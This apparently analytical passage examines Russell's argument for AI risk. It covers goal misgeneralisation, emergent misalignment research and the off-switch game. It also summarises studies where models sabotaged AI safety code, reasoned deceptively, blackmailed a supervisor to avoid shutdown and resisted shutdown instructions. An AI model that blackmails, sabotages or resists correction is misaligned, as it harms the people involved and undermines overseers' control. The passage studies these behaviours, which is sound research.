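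A common goal can be written as G(w), a score that depends only on the state of the world w. An indexical goal also depends on who holds it, so it is written as G(w, i), where i is the holder. Suppose a robot r watches a human h get coffee every morning, which raises G(w, h). The robot could learn to raise G(w, h) too, and make her coffee, or it could learn to raise G(w, r), and get coffee for itself. Russell's assistance game is meant to produce the first result. As the Future of Life Institute describes it, the robot should discover that coffee matters to the person and not to itself. Imitation does not ensure this, because people write "I want" about their own goals, and the model learns to continue the text from the same first-person point of view.

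A coffee-seeking robot would merely be wasteful. The more serious problem is goals that one party can achieve only at another's expense, such as status, political office or control of a scarce resource. Russell's extreme example is becoming ruler of the universe. If a human and a robot both have that goal, at most one of them can succeed, and the conflict gets worse for the human as the robot becomes more capable. Russell says people have many indexical goals and concludes, "Imitation learning is not alignment."

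But common goals are not automatically safe. The machine that reversed ocean acidification and used up the oxygen had a common goal that left out preserving the oxygen. Getting the holder right is not enough either. If h wants to rule the world, a machine that faithfully raises G(w, h) is a disaster for everyone else.

Russell's argument also has a gap, which appears in his own testimony. He describes a stage of training in which paid people write both halves of a conversation, with one of them playing a polite and helpful machine. That person writes on the user's behalf, so a model that imitates that half learns to pursue the user's goals rather than the writer's own. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda from DeepMind, makes the general claim that an agent that imitates aligned human behaviour well enough should also be aligned. Its main objection to imitation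 was that an agent rarely outperforms the people it imitates.

The helpful conversations number in the thousands, while the rest of the training text ran to hundreds of billions of words even for the ChatGPT of 2023. The conversations could still have more influence on the finished model, because they come later and closely resemble how people use it.

### Several goals that fit the same rewards

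Reinforcement learning can produce goals that nobody specified, even when the reward is correct. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that earns high reward in training, then competently pursues it in new situations where it conflicts with the intended goal.

In a hypothetical example, an agent starts on square 5 of a corridor with squares numbered 0 to 10, and earns a reward of 1 for touching a coin. In every training level the coin is on square 10. An agent that has learned to reach the coin scores 1 each time, and so does an agent that has learned to go right. Training changes the agent only in response to reward, so the scores provide no basis for favouring the intended goal. The agent will tend to learn whichever goal is easier, and going right doesn't require it to recognise a coin.

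If the coin is now placed at random on any of the other ten squares, "reach the coin" still scores 1 every time, but "go right" succeeds on squares 6 to 10 and fails on squares 0 to 4, so it averages 0.5. The designers could have prevented this failure by varying the training levels. If the coin had been on the left in one level out of a hundred, "go right" would have averaged 0.99 in training, and the rewards would have slightly favoured the intended goal.

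Lauro Langosco and colleagues ran a real version of this experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game, with the coin always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent avoided obstacles as skilfully as before but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The agent was tiny compared with a modern language model, but the experiment remains a clean demonstration because the researchers knew exactly what they had rewarded and the reward was not flawed.

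Larger systems have the same problem in less visible forms. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, gives the example of training in which every gold object is a coin. An agent whose goal is to get gold coins and an agent whose goal is to get anything gold behave identically until they encounter a gold object that isn't a coin, such as a ring. Varied training data removes some of these ambiguities, but designers can vary only the features they think of.

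Sometimes the reward favours the unwanted goal. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider human raters who hold some false beliefs. If the raters are wrong about 2% of the questions, a model that always tells the truth will lose marks on those questions, while a model that aims to convince the raters will not. This case falls between explicit and implicit misalignment, because the reward was faulty but nobody stated "be convincing" as an objective. Ngo and colleagues also point out that acquiring resources helps with many real-world tasks, so training could reinforce it repeatedly until the model seeks resources for their own sake. They expect a model to end up with several goals, some aligned and some not, much as people have conflicting drives.

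### Emergent misalignment

The best-known experiments on unstated dispositions in language models began by accident. For *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. The set contained 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had a security hole and no warning about it.

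The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In some answers it called for AI to enslave humans, and in others it praised Nazi ideology. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. After the same kind of fine-tuning, the rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment, and they and others have since produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and several other kinds of data.

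In the comparison groups, models trained on secure code stayed aligned, and so did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The code alone therefore doesn't explain the effect, and the team hypothesizes that the cause is the apparent intent behind it. Someone who secretly adds security holes to a stranger's program is probably malicious in other ways, and the model seems to have taken on those traits too.

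This fits the imitation argument quite well. The 6,000 examples contained no Nazi sympathies, so the association must have come from elsewhere, most likely from human text. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found further signs of an earlier origin. They recorded models' internal activity as the models processed the test questions, before any narrow fine-tuning, and could partly predict from it which questions would draw misaligned answers afterwards. They also tried various learning schedules on one narrow task, looking for a model that learned it equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong example, which suggests that becoming misaligned in general may be an easier change for the network than becoming misaligned on one task alone.

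Betley and colleagues, however, describe the harmful behaviour in emergent misalignment as diffuse and not directed at any goal, and they distinguish it from goal misgeneralisation for that reason. It therefore shouldn't be treated as a demonstration of hidden goals. When a model praises Hitler in one answer and recommends a dangerous dose of medicine in the next, the answers don't evidently serve any goal. Another AI model graded the answers, and Betley and colleagues warn that their questions may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

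In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 generate sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 187, the section of the California penal code on murder. Another model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned. Someone reading that dataset line by line would have found only numbers, so careful reading of training data does not reliably reveal what a model will absorb from it.

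### From cheating to sabotage

All these researchers trained their models on data made for their experiments, and a company would not normally teach its assistant to write insecure code. But reward hacking does occur in ordinary training. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied its side effects in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025).

The researchers first gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks where they knew cheating was possible. As the model learned to cheat, its scores on tests of other kinds of misbehaviour got worse. When they asked about its goals, its private reasoning was deceptive about half the time, describing harmful aims while trying to appear safe. When they had it work on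 code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts, although nobody had rewarded deception or sabotage.

The set-up made cheating more likely than normal, so these figures are not estimates for commercial models. But the tasks and the training method were real, so this is the strongest evidence so far that ordinary reinforcement learning could produce unstated dispositions as a by-product.

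*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports the same pattern. Misalignment rose at about the point when models began to reward-hack, and it did not rise in models that never learned to. The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions present this cheating as acceptable. Models trained this way still cheated but scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to cheat. As with the insecure code, what a model learns from an action appears to depend on what the action implies about whoever performs it.

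The researchers then tried to get the same protection by training the model on documents written to teach it that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model came to assert this much more often, even when the researchers argued against it, but the training did not protect it from emergent misalignment. A model's statements about its own values are therefore a poor guide to how further training will change its behaviour.

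### Whether further training removes it

Some evidence supports a more optimistic reading, that these failures are shallow and developers can easily train them away. Betley and colleagues cite a study of persona features by Miles Wang and others, which found that emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, and that training afterwards on a fairly small number of benign examples reduced it notably. A result from August 2026, in which automated AI researchers mitigated ten alignment failures, also supports this reading. It is less reassuring about failures that nobody has noticed, because someone has to identify a failure before assigning a human or automated researcher to fix it.

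Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, give the main reason for doubt. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Both models looked almost perfectly aligned on the standard questions, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. The researchers then asked the same questions but told the models to format their answers as Python, the language of the insecure examples.

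| Share of insecure code | Model | Misaligned, standard questions | Misaligned, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Some misalignment remained under the Python instruction even when only 5% of the data was insecure code. Similarly, models trained on up to 10,000 helpful examples after the insecure code passed the standard tests but still failed when the prompt contained cues related to code. After inoculation prompting, prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt could still trigger misaligned answers, even if they had the opposite meaning.

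In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model answered ordinary questions normally. But when they changed a question about relieving boredom on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. A developer who didn't know about the fish recipes would have had no reason to ask about fishing.

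These fixes are still worth using because they often eliminated misalignment when there was no cue and reduced it when there was one. Inoculation also worked better in conditions closer to how companies train their models. The experiments were small and artificial, but MacDiarmid and colleagues found much the same at Anthropic. After standard safety training, their cheating model behaved well in chat but remained misaligned in some tasks where it acted as an agent. When misalignment seems easy to train away, it may often have been removed only in the situations the developers checked.

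Changing a model's internal activity directly has also been only a partial remedy so far. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned responses from zero to 40.7%. The researchers then shifted the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty. It then scored higher on an honesty test than the original model, but 20% to 25% of its responses were still misaligned.

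### Characters and preferences

On another reading, the misbehaviour is real but the model has no goals of its own. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds set out this view in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), which describes a chatbot as playing many possible characters at once. They illustrate it with the game of twenty questions, in which a person picks an object and sticks to it. If a language model is asked to reveal its object several times from the same point in the game, it may name a different one each time, because it never settled on one. Every object will fit the answers it has already given. On this view, the model doesn't settle on a goal either.

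The reading explains Sydney's behavior, the spread from insecure code to broadly malicious behavior, and misalignment that depends on whether a question mentions fish. It also fits the "toxic persona" that Wang and colleagues found, a pattern of internal activity that grew stronger when they trained a model on insecure code and then appeared in unrelated conversations.

A related, more optimistic claim is that post-training, the stage after text prediction, gives the model a mostly helpful character. The original GPT-4o's zero rate of misaligned answers supports this. So does an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model on insecure code. The version that had not been through post-training gave misaligned answers more often than the post-trained one. This suggests that the helpful character offers some resistance, though Betley and colleagues advise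 caution about the size of the difference because some answers were hard to classify.

Neither claim is very reassuring about AI agents. Shanahan and his co-authors acknowledge that a model that is only playing a deceptive character can do real damage if it has access to email and a bank account. And if computer code is what cues a model to play a bad character, a coding agent will encounter that cue throughout its work.

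The main evidence against the role-play reading comes from measurements of preferences. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, over and over, and checked whether the choices fitted together. They gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and modelled the probability that a system prefers A to B as

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

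where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the choices were arbitrary, no set of utilities would predict them well. In larger models the fit was good, and circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, were rarer. Some of the preferences were ones no developer would have chosen. GPT-4o's answers, for example, implied that lives in some countries were worth several times as much as lives in others.

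This is good evidence that a large model's answers have a stable pattern, and it counts against the idea that models draw at random on opinions they have read. It is weaker evidence that models have goals. The models had to choose one option, so even a model with no preference would have given an answer, and a small consistent bias could look like a value. The choices were also hypothetical, and a model might not act on them, just as a person may tell a pollster that she cares deeply about the rainforest and never do anything about it. The result is also compatible with a model that reliably plays one character, since a well-drawn character has consistent preferences too.

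### What would tell the readings apart

If a model has a goal, its behaviour should change in whatever way the goal requires. Suppose researchers suspect that a model favours the company that made it. They could have it review code, recommend suppliers and summarise news, and arrange the tasks so that favouring the company requires praise in one, silence in another and a false error report in a third. A learned habit of praising the company would affect only the task that requires praise. If the model favoured the company in all three, and the tasks shared no wording that could act as a cue, a goal would be the better explanation. The evidence for a goal would be stronger still if the model accepted a lower score on its assigned task in order to favour the company.

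A lasting goal should also persist across new conversations and different openings. On the role-play reading, these changes should usually bring a different character, and the same bias should not reappear without a cue. By this standard, the fish recipes and the Python format support the role-play reading, as does most of the work on emergent misalignment. The sabotage in Anthropic's experiment is harder to classify. It seemed to serve a purpose, since the code would have helped people detect cheating if it had been left intact, but a model playing a cheat might do the same.

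Researchers could also look inside the model for one internal pattern that predicts its choices across unrelated tasks. If altering that pattern changed all those choices together, they would have come close to observing a goal directly. The toxic persona is a step in this direction, although it corresponds to a type of person rather than to anything that person wants. Russell's 2023 claim that nobody can determine a model's objectives is still roughly true, though less so than when he made it.

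## Why a wrong objective could lead to loss of control

Russell's second premise is that a sufficiently capable machine will override people who try to correct it or switch it off. He thinks almost any objective will make the machine act as if it wanted to survive, even if nobody gave it that wish.

### The robot that fetches coffee

An instrumental goal, such as staying switched on or gaining resources, is one an agent pursues because it helps with almost any other goal. In Scientific American, Russell gives the example of a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee. Because it can't fetch coffee if somebody has switched it off, it has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere.

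Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought this confused machines with animals. He argued that evolution gave people a drive to survive and dominate, which an intelligent machine need not have. Russell answered him in a 2019 online exchange, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards. The agent is rewarded only for delivering coffee. A human has a small chance of switching the agent off, and the agent can press a button that switches off the human. Under the best policy, the agent presses the button, even though the model includes "no hatred, no desire for power".

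Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human stops the robot on 1% of trips. The robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button, so it presses the button for a gain of 0.01.

LeCun replied that the robot's interest in surviving ends once it has delivered the coffee. He also thought that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine open-ended objectives with no safeguards, and that a competent one would be able to add new terms to the objective as problems appeared. The first reply limits the argument, since a robot with a five-minute errand would gain little from controlling a power grid, but in Russell's example the harm happens before the delivery. The reply about safeguards is better, because the robot would leave the button alone if the objective also included a penalty of more than 0.01 for harming a person.

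Russell replies that the designer will probably miss some of the penalties, which is the Midas problem again. The designer could try to add the missing ones later, but a machine pursuing its present objective has a reason to prevent that correction. Russell is right about a machine whose only objective is to get coffee. How far his argument applies to real machines depends on what else their objectives contain, and his philosophical critics focus on this question.

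### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues including Russell, uses a very simple assistance game to model when a machine would let people switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know how much a certain action is worth to her. It moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing her; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, which means announcing the action and waiting for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

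Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and that she knows which.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring is best because she stops the action in exactly those cases where it would hurt her. The general rule, if she always decides correctly, is that deferring beats the better of the other two options by

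min{ Pr(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], Pr(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] },

where U is the action's value to her. The first term is the expected benefit from the good cases and the second is the expected harm from the bad ones. In the example they are 6 and 8, so the advantage is 6. Both terms are above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. Even a robot that is 99% sure of itself has some reason to leave the switch alone.

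The robot has no reason to defer to the human if it is certain what the action is worth. If that value is +10, acting and deferring both give 10. If the human wrongly stops good actions 10% of the time, deferring gives only 9, and the robot does better by bypassing her. A machine built on the standard model is just as certain of its objective. When a person reaches for the off switch, the machine gets no new information about what it should be trying to do and only stands to lose by letting her use it.

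Real people make mistakes, and the robot tolerates fewer of them as it becomes more confident. The last column of this table applies when the human stops good actions and allows bad ones at the same rate.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting | Deferring to a human who never errs | Human error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
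| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

People would sometimes want a machine to ignore them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and they think it would be irresponsible for the car to give the child an off switch. The toddler's decision to use it would provide hardly any information about whether the car was driving well. Similarly, a robot has no reason to allow itself to be struck by lightning, even if the strike happened to prevent a mistake. A robot defers to people because it expects them to switch it off for good reasons.

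Designers could make a robot artificially unsure of everything, but that would make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss in usefulness grew as the robot had more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

### When an uncertain machine stops deferring

Russell has called the off-switch problem "really the core of the problem of control for intelligent systems". His solution works in the model, but several critics have found that it depends on the designers getting other things right.

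*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when the robot in an assistance game, technically called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), has a programming error. In the paper's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 in half of cases and −50 in the other half. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code that makes it value the disastrous case at +54. A faulty robot doesn't know which case it is in, but it rates the risky action above the safe one in both, so it ignores the human's advice. This leads to disaster in 5% of games, which lowers the average payoff across all games by 2.5, more than the other games can add. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, since the faulty robot has no reason to obey it.

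When Carey instead hard-coded the robot to obey the shutdown command, the expected result rose to 0.9. This works only if the robot can't avoid situations where people can give the command. He also tried rewarding the robot for shutting down. With a large reward, even a properly working robot shut itself down. When the reward matched what the robot expected to lose, its behavior depended on whether avoiding the command brought a slight loss or a slight gain. Carey prefers a small, simple shutdown module whose code people can verify and which the rest of the system has no incentive to remove.

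Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also funded Carey's work, raises a related objection. He argues that a machine gains nothing more by deferring to humans once it has learned all it can about their preferences. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People tell it that they need to stay in charge because it can't be sure what the colour is. It asks them, and once they answer red, it has no further reason to defer to them.

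Russell replied, in the same piece, that no properly designed machine would get into this state. It should start with a weak prior, which spreads probability over many possible human preferences, and it should never become certain. The paperclip AI is certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero. He added that a machine whose final estimate of human preferences was only 0.1% wrong would still give people at least 99.9% of the value available, which is probably much more than they would get on their own.

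Yudkowsky answered that a machine would stop asking once it expected that more evidence wouldn't be worth collecting, even if it was still uncertain. It can also foresee reaching this point, so it has a reason to protect itself beforehand.

Yudkowsky is right on this narrow point. The table shows that a robot that is 99% confident stops deferring once people are wrong 2% of the time. Russell's figure of 99.9% also measures the error by the harm it does. An objective can look almost right on paper and still do enormous harm, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved for objectives that leave something out. But if a machine ends up with a nearly correct idea of what people want, it matters much less that they can't switch it off. People most need the switch when the machine's idea is badly wrong, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the switch will work then.

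An AI could also have reason to bypass its user without any programming error. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant deciding whether to book a hotel. The assistant estimates that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value equally likely, so booking at once has an expected value of 40. Asking her first has an expected value of 40.5 if her answer is reliable, but booking without asking is better if the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2%. People often misjudge what they want, and sometimes lie about it, so an error rate above 1.2% is plausible. The assistant could also ask and then ignore her answer.

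Neth accepts that ignoring a mistaken person may be the right choice, provided the machine started with sensible beliefs about human preferences. But the assistance game was supposed to spare designers from having to write those preferences down correctly, and writing down the right starting beliefs is probably just as hard. Neth also objects that the theorem requires a machine that is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating takes too much computation in general, so a real machine could only approximate it. This second objection seems less pressing, since a machine with a small chance of updating badly would still have a reason to defer in most ordinary cases.

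Researchers are still working out how much a machine can learn from watching people. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that a single action may leave a person's goal in doubt even if she acts perfectly rationally. Suppose that anyone making tea takes out the kettle, while people making coffee are equally likely to take out the kettle or the espresso machine. If tea and coffee start out equally likely, a robot that sees someone take out the kettle should conclude there is only a two-thirds chance that she is making tea. The paper proposes that people choose their actions partly to inform the robot, and that the robot take this into account when interpreting them. This may help, but it requires people to be good at teaching the robot.

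Others have tried to make machines indifferent to how long they run. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, building on work by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, trained simple agents to collect coins efficiently for however long a game lasted, without preferring longer games to shorter ones. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this training makes agents less useful. In one of his examples, an agent can extend a two-step game by three steps and collect more coins. An agent trained this way chooses between the short and long games at random, however many more coins it could collect in the long one.

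### Tests on current models

In 2025 two groups tested whether existing models would resist replacement or shutdown. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several companies the job of managing email at a fictional firm. In one scenario the emails showed that a supervisor was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

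These figures aren't rates for ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the scenario to give the model a strong motive, an obvious means and few other ways of achieving its goal. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail 55.1% of the time when it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, against 6.5% when it stated that it was being tested. This counts against the possibility that the model took such a neat plot for fiction and knowingly played its part, although what a model writes about its situation may not be what drives its choice.

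Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute made a wider criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on scheming AI to 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers relied too much on anecdotes and described what they saw in overly human terms.

In a simpler test, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research had 13 models work through a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it went on to answer more problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

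As Thorstad points out, the researchers had told the models to finish a task, and the models had no reason to think the shutdown was more than an interruption. The more interesting results therefore came after the researchers told them to allow it. Resistance then fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers spelled out that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. That fell to 2% when they said that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

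Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind extended this clarification in tests of three leading models. Resistance disappeared once they explained how the model should let the shutdown happen. It also disappeared when they told the model that they were shutting it down to wipe it and replace it with a more capable one. If the models had been trying to survive, this explanation should have made them resist more.

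Most of the resistance in Palisade's test probably came from conflicting instructions. That is only partly reassuring, because Russell's coffee robot has no wish to survive either and resists shutdown only because it has a job to finish. Unlike the coffee robot, though, GPT-5 and o3 almost entirely stopped resisting when clearly asked to allow the shutdown. Grok 4 kept working in about two-thirds of runs even after being plainly told to allow it.

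Thorstad accepts that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations, but he doesn't think it follows that future models will resist when their actions would cause an existential catastrophe. Besides the effect of clearer instructions, he notes that nothing harmful was at stake in Palisade's task, that it was one study of one task, and that most of the resistance came from one of the 13 models. These are fair points about Palisade's result, but the point about harm doesn't apply to Anthropic's study, where the models chose to harm somebody. All the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

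The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was more realistic, but the agents seem to have been pursuing a test score rather than survival or power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found no public example of a misaligned AI system seeking power, and judged the evidence "concerning but inconclusive". Several of the six AI safety researchers Hadshar interviewed said that experiments were only a small part of their reasons for worry. In tests since then, models have resisted shutdown in artificial settings, but none has tried to gain lasting control over people, so the case for premise 2 still rests mainly on theory.

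### From useful to catastrophic

Money would help most people get what they want, but very few of them would rob a bank for it, even if they were sure of getting away with it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses this comparison to separate three claims that people often run together:

1. Power would help a wide range of agents achieve their goals.
2. A wide range of agents would therefore pursue power.
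3. They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

The first claim is easy to accept, and the coffee robot illustrates it, but only the third implies a catastrophe. An agent usually has several goals, so it may not do what would best serve one of them if that would harm the others. The coffee robot has no such restraint because its designers gave it only one goal.

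Advocates of the argument usually get from the first claim to the third by adding that the machines will be misaligned. Thorstad replies that misalignment is a matter of degree. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but would endanger nobody. He offers two readings that would be strong enough to support the conclusion. In "catastrophic underweighting", the machine gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In "rapid swamping", it values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh that harm.

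A made-up example shows how underweighting differs from swamping. Let W be the penalty a machine assigns to disempowering humanity, and G what it would gain by doing so. The machine goes ahead if it can and if G is greater than W. Suppose W should be a million. In underweighting, W is too low. If it is only 100, the machine will go ahead for a gain of 500. In swamping, W is the correct million, but the machine gets one point for every widget it makes and could make ten million widgets if people were out of the way. A limit on how many widgets count would prevent swamping.

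Russell's Midas argument is, in effect, that W will be close to zero because people will forget to mention it. Thorstad thinks this is plausible for machines whose designers write every goal by hand, but not for systems that learn from human language. He takes an example from Russell's *Human Compatible*, in which a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone alive tumours to run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this. It refused and answered that its goal would be to save lives, not to cause unnecessary harm.

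This is weak evidence, since the model was answering a question in a chat and had no means of infecting anybody. Betley and colleagues also made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by fine-tuning it on insecure code, so its good answers don't show that its values are very stable. Thorstad's argument from the known cases of goal misgeneralisation is stronger. In one, an agent trained to open chests came to value keys and collected them instead. Many of these cases involve very simple systems, and none comes close to showing a capable machine that gives human survival almost no weight.

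Some researchers have tried to prove that machines will seek power. The best-known result is from Alexander Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simplified case, a machine can either shut down or enter a room from which it can reach either of two other states. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three outcomes. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so the best policy avoids it in the other four. If the room led to 99 states, shutdown would be best in only 1% of the possible assignments. In this sense, keeping options open is the best policy under most objectives.

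Thorstad makes two good objections. The first is that counting objectives doesn't show which ones training will produce. There are many more ways for Thorstad to harm an old lady than to help her across the road, but that doesn't make him likely to harm her. In the second, he replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which a machine can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most objectives favour going there. So either the danger is easy to remove, or the count is a poor guide to what a machine would do. The theorem shows that a machine can have a reason to avoid shutdown without any special drive to survive, but it gives little indication of how likely this is.

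In his paper on shutdown, Thorstad also argues that a request to stop changes the machine's situation. He compares the machine to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but prefers to drop it when he tells it to. A machine might prefer to keep running until people ask it to stop, and then prefer to stop because it takes the request as a sign that something is badly wrong. Deference works the same way in the off-switch game, so Thorstad and Russell largely agree about what would make a machine accept correction. But Thorstad thinks machines trained on human language could well care enough about what people want to accept it, whereas Russell thinks designers will have to build them differently.

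Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments don't establish the third claim, though he doesn't say he has shown it to be false. Other philosophers give the same considerations more weight. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that alignment will save humanity, and their reasons include the usefulness of power and self-preservation, the likelihood of conflicting goals and the poor record of existing alignment methods. Goldstein also co-wrote a 2023 paper that Thorstad cites in support of his view of language models.

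Premise 2 also depends on what "sufficiently capable" means. In his 2026 conversation with Gilman, Russell spoke of a "loss-of-control transition", after which AI systems can achieve their objectives whatever people want. In the words Gardels quotes in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell places this transition in the future, although Gardels reports him as saying that AI has now crossed it. Russell also describes an earlier transition, when the time left before loss of control becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. He says that most people he talks to think this earlier point has passed, which is informal evidence at best.

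Russell's argument needs premise 2 to hold for every sufficiently capable machine with a wrong objective, and that is too strong. A machine whose objective was slightly wrong would accept correction if it gave enough weight to human control. But the danger could come from a single machine, if it gave human control almost no weight and nobody could stop it. So even if Thorstad is right that most machines wouldn't seek power to a catastrophic degree, people would still have to worry about the exceptions. LeCun's answer was that a second machine, designed only to neutralise the first, would win every time if it had similar computing power. Somebody would have to have built that second machine in time, and people would still have to be able to control it.

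## Competition between companies

Russell's third premise is that people will build and deploy dangerous machines anyway, and the most obvious reason is competition between the companies that make them. One worry is that rivalry leads companies to train and release misaligned systems they would otherwise have held back. Another is that a company is a kind of optimiser whose objective, profit, differs from what people care about. This second worry applies even to a monopolist. An agreement between companies to slow down could address the first worry but not the second, because they could still make money at everyone else's expense.

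### The company as a machine

"Think of the fossil fuel industry as an AI system," Russell told John Thornhill of the Financial Times, in an interview that the NZ Herald reprinted. Russell argues that society gave the industry the fixed objective of maximising its profit, and that the industry, a machine with human components, has outwitted the rest of humanity and won.

The comparison is partly sound. An oil company's accounts leave out damage to the climate, much as Midas's wish left out his food. Some oil companies also resisted correction by lobbying against proposed limits on emissions and funding campaigns to cast doubt on climate science, which looks a lot like a machine protecting its objective.

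But an industry is many companies, not a single agent. A single profit-maximiser that owned all the world's oil would pump less and charge more, as the OPEC countries try to do by agreement. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1974 that this makes the monopolist the conservationist's friend. The world burns so much oil partly because producers compete and partly because customers want cheap fuel, so it is a stretch to say that the industry outwitted everybody. The comparison works better for lobbying, where the companies want the same thing and act together.

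A company's objective can change too. Directors can usually give up some profit for other aims, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that has directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Governments can also change which actions are profitable. A carbon tax, for example, makes companies pay for emissions that their profit calculations would otherwise leave out.

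The biggest difference is that a company is made up of people. It can do only what its staff are willing to do, and they may refuse, leak or resign. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) links OpenAI's turn towards caution in September 2026 partly to resignations and to warnings from former researchers. A company that replaced most of its staff with AI agents would lose much of this check. Even if the agents did exactly what the company wanted, and nobody inside it would call them misaligned, the company would be much closer to Russell's machine. His comparison is therefore better as a warning about highly automated companies than as a description of existing ones.

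### A game with two firms

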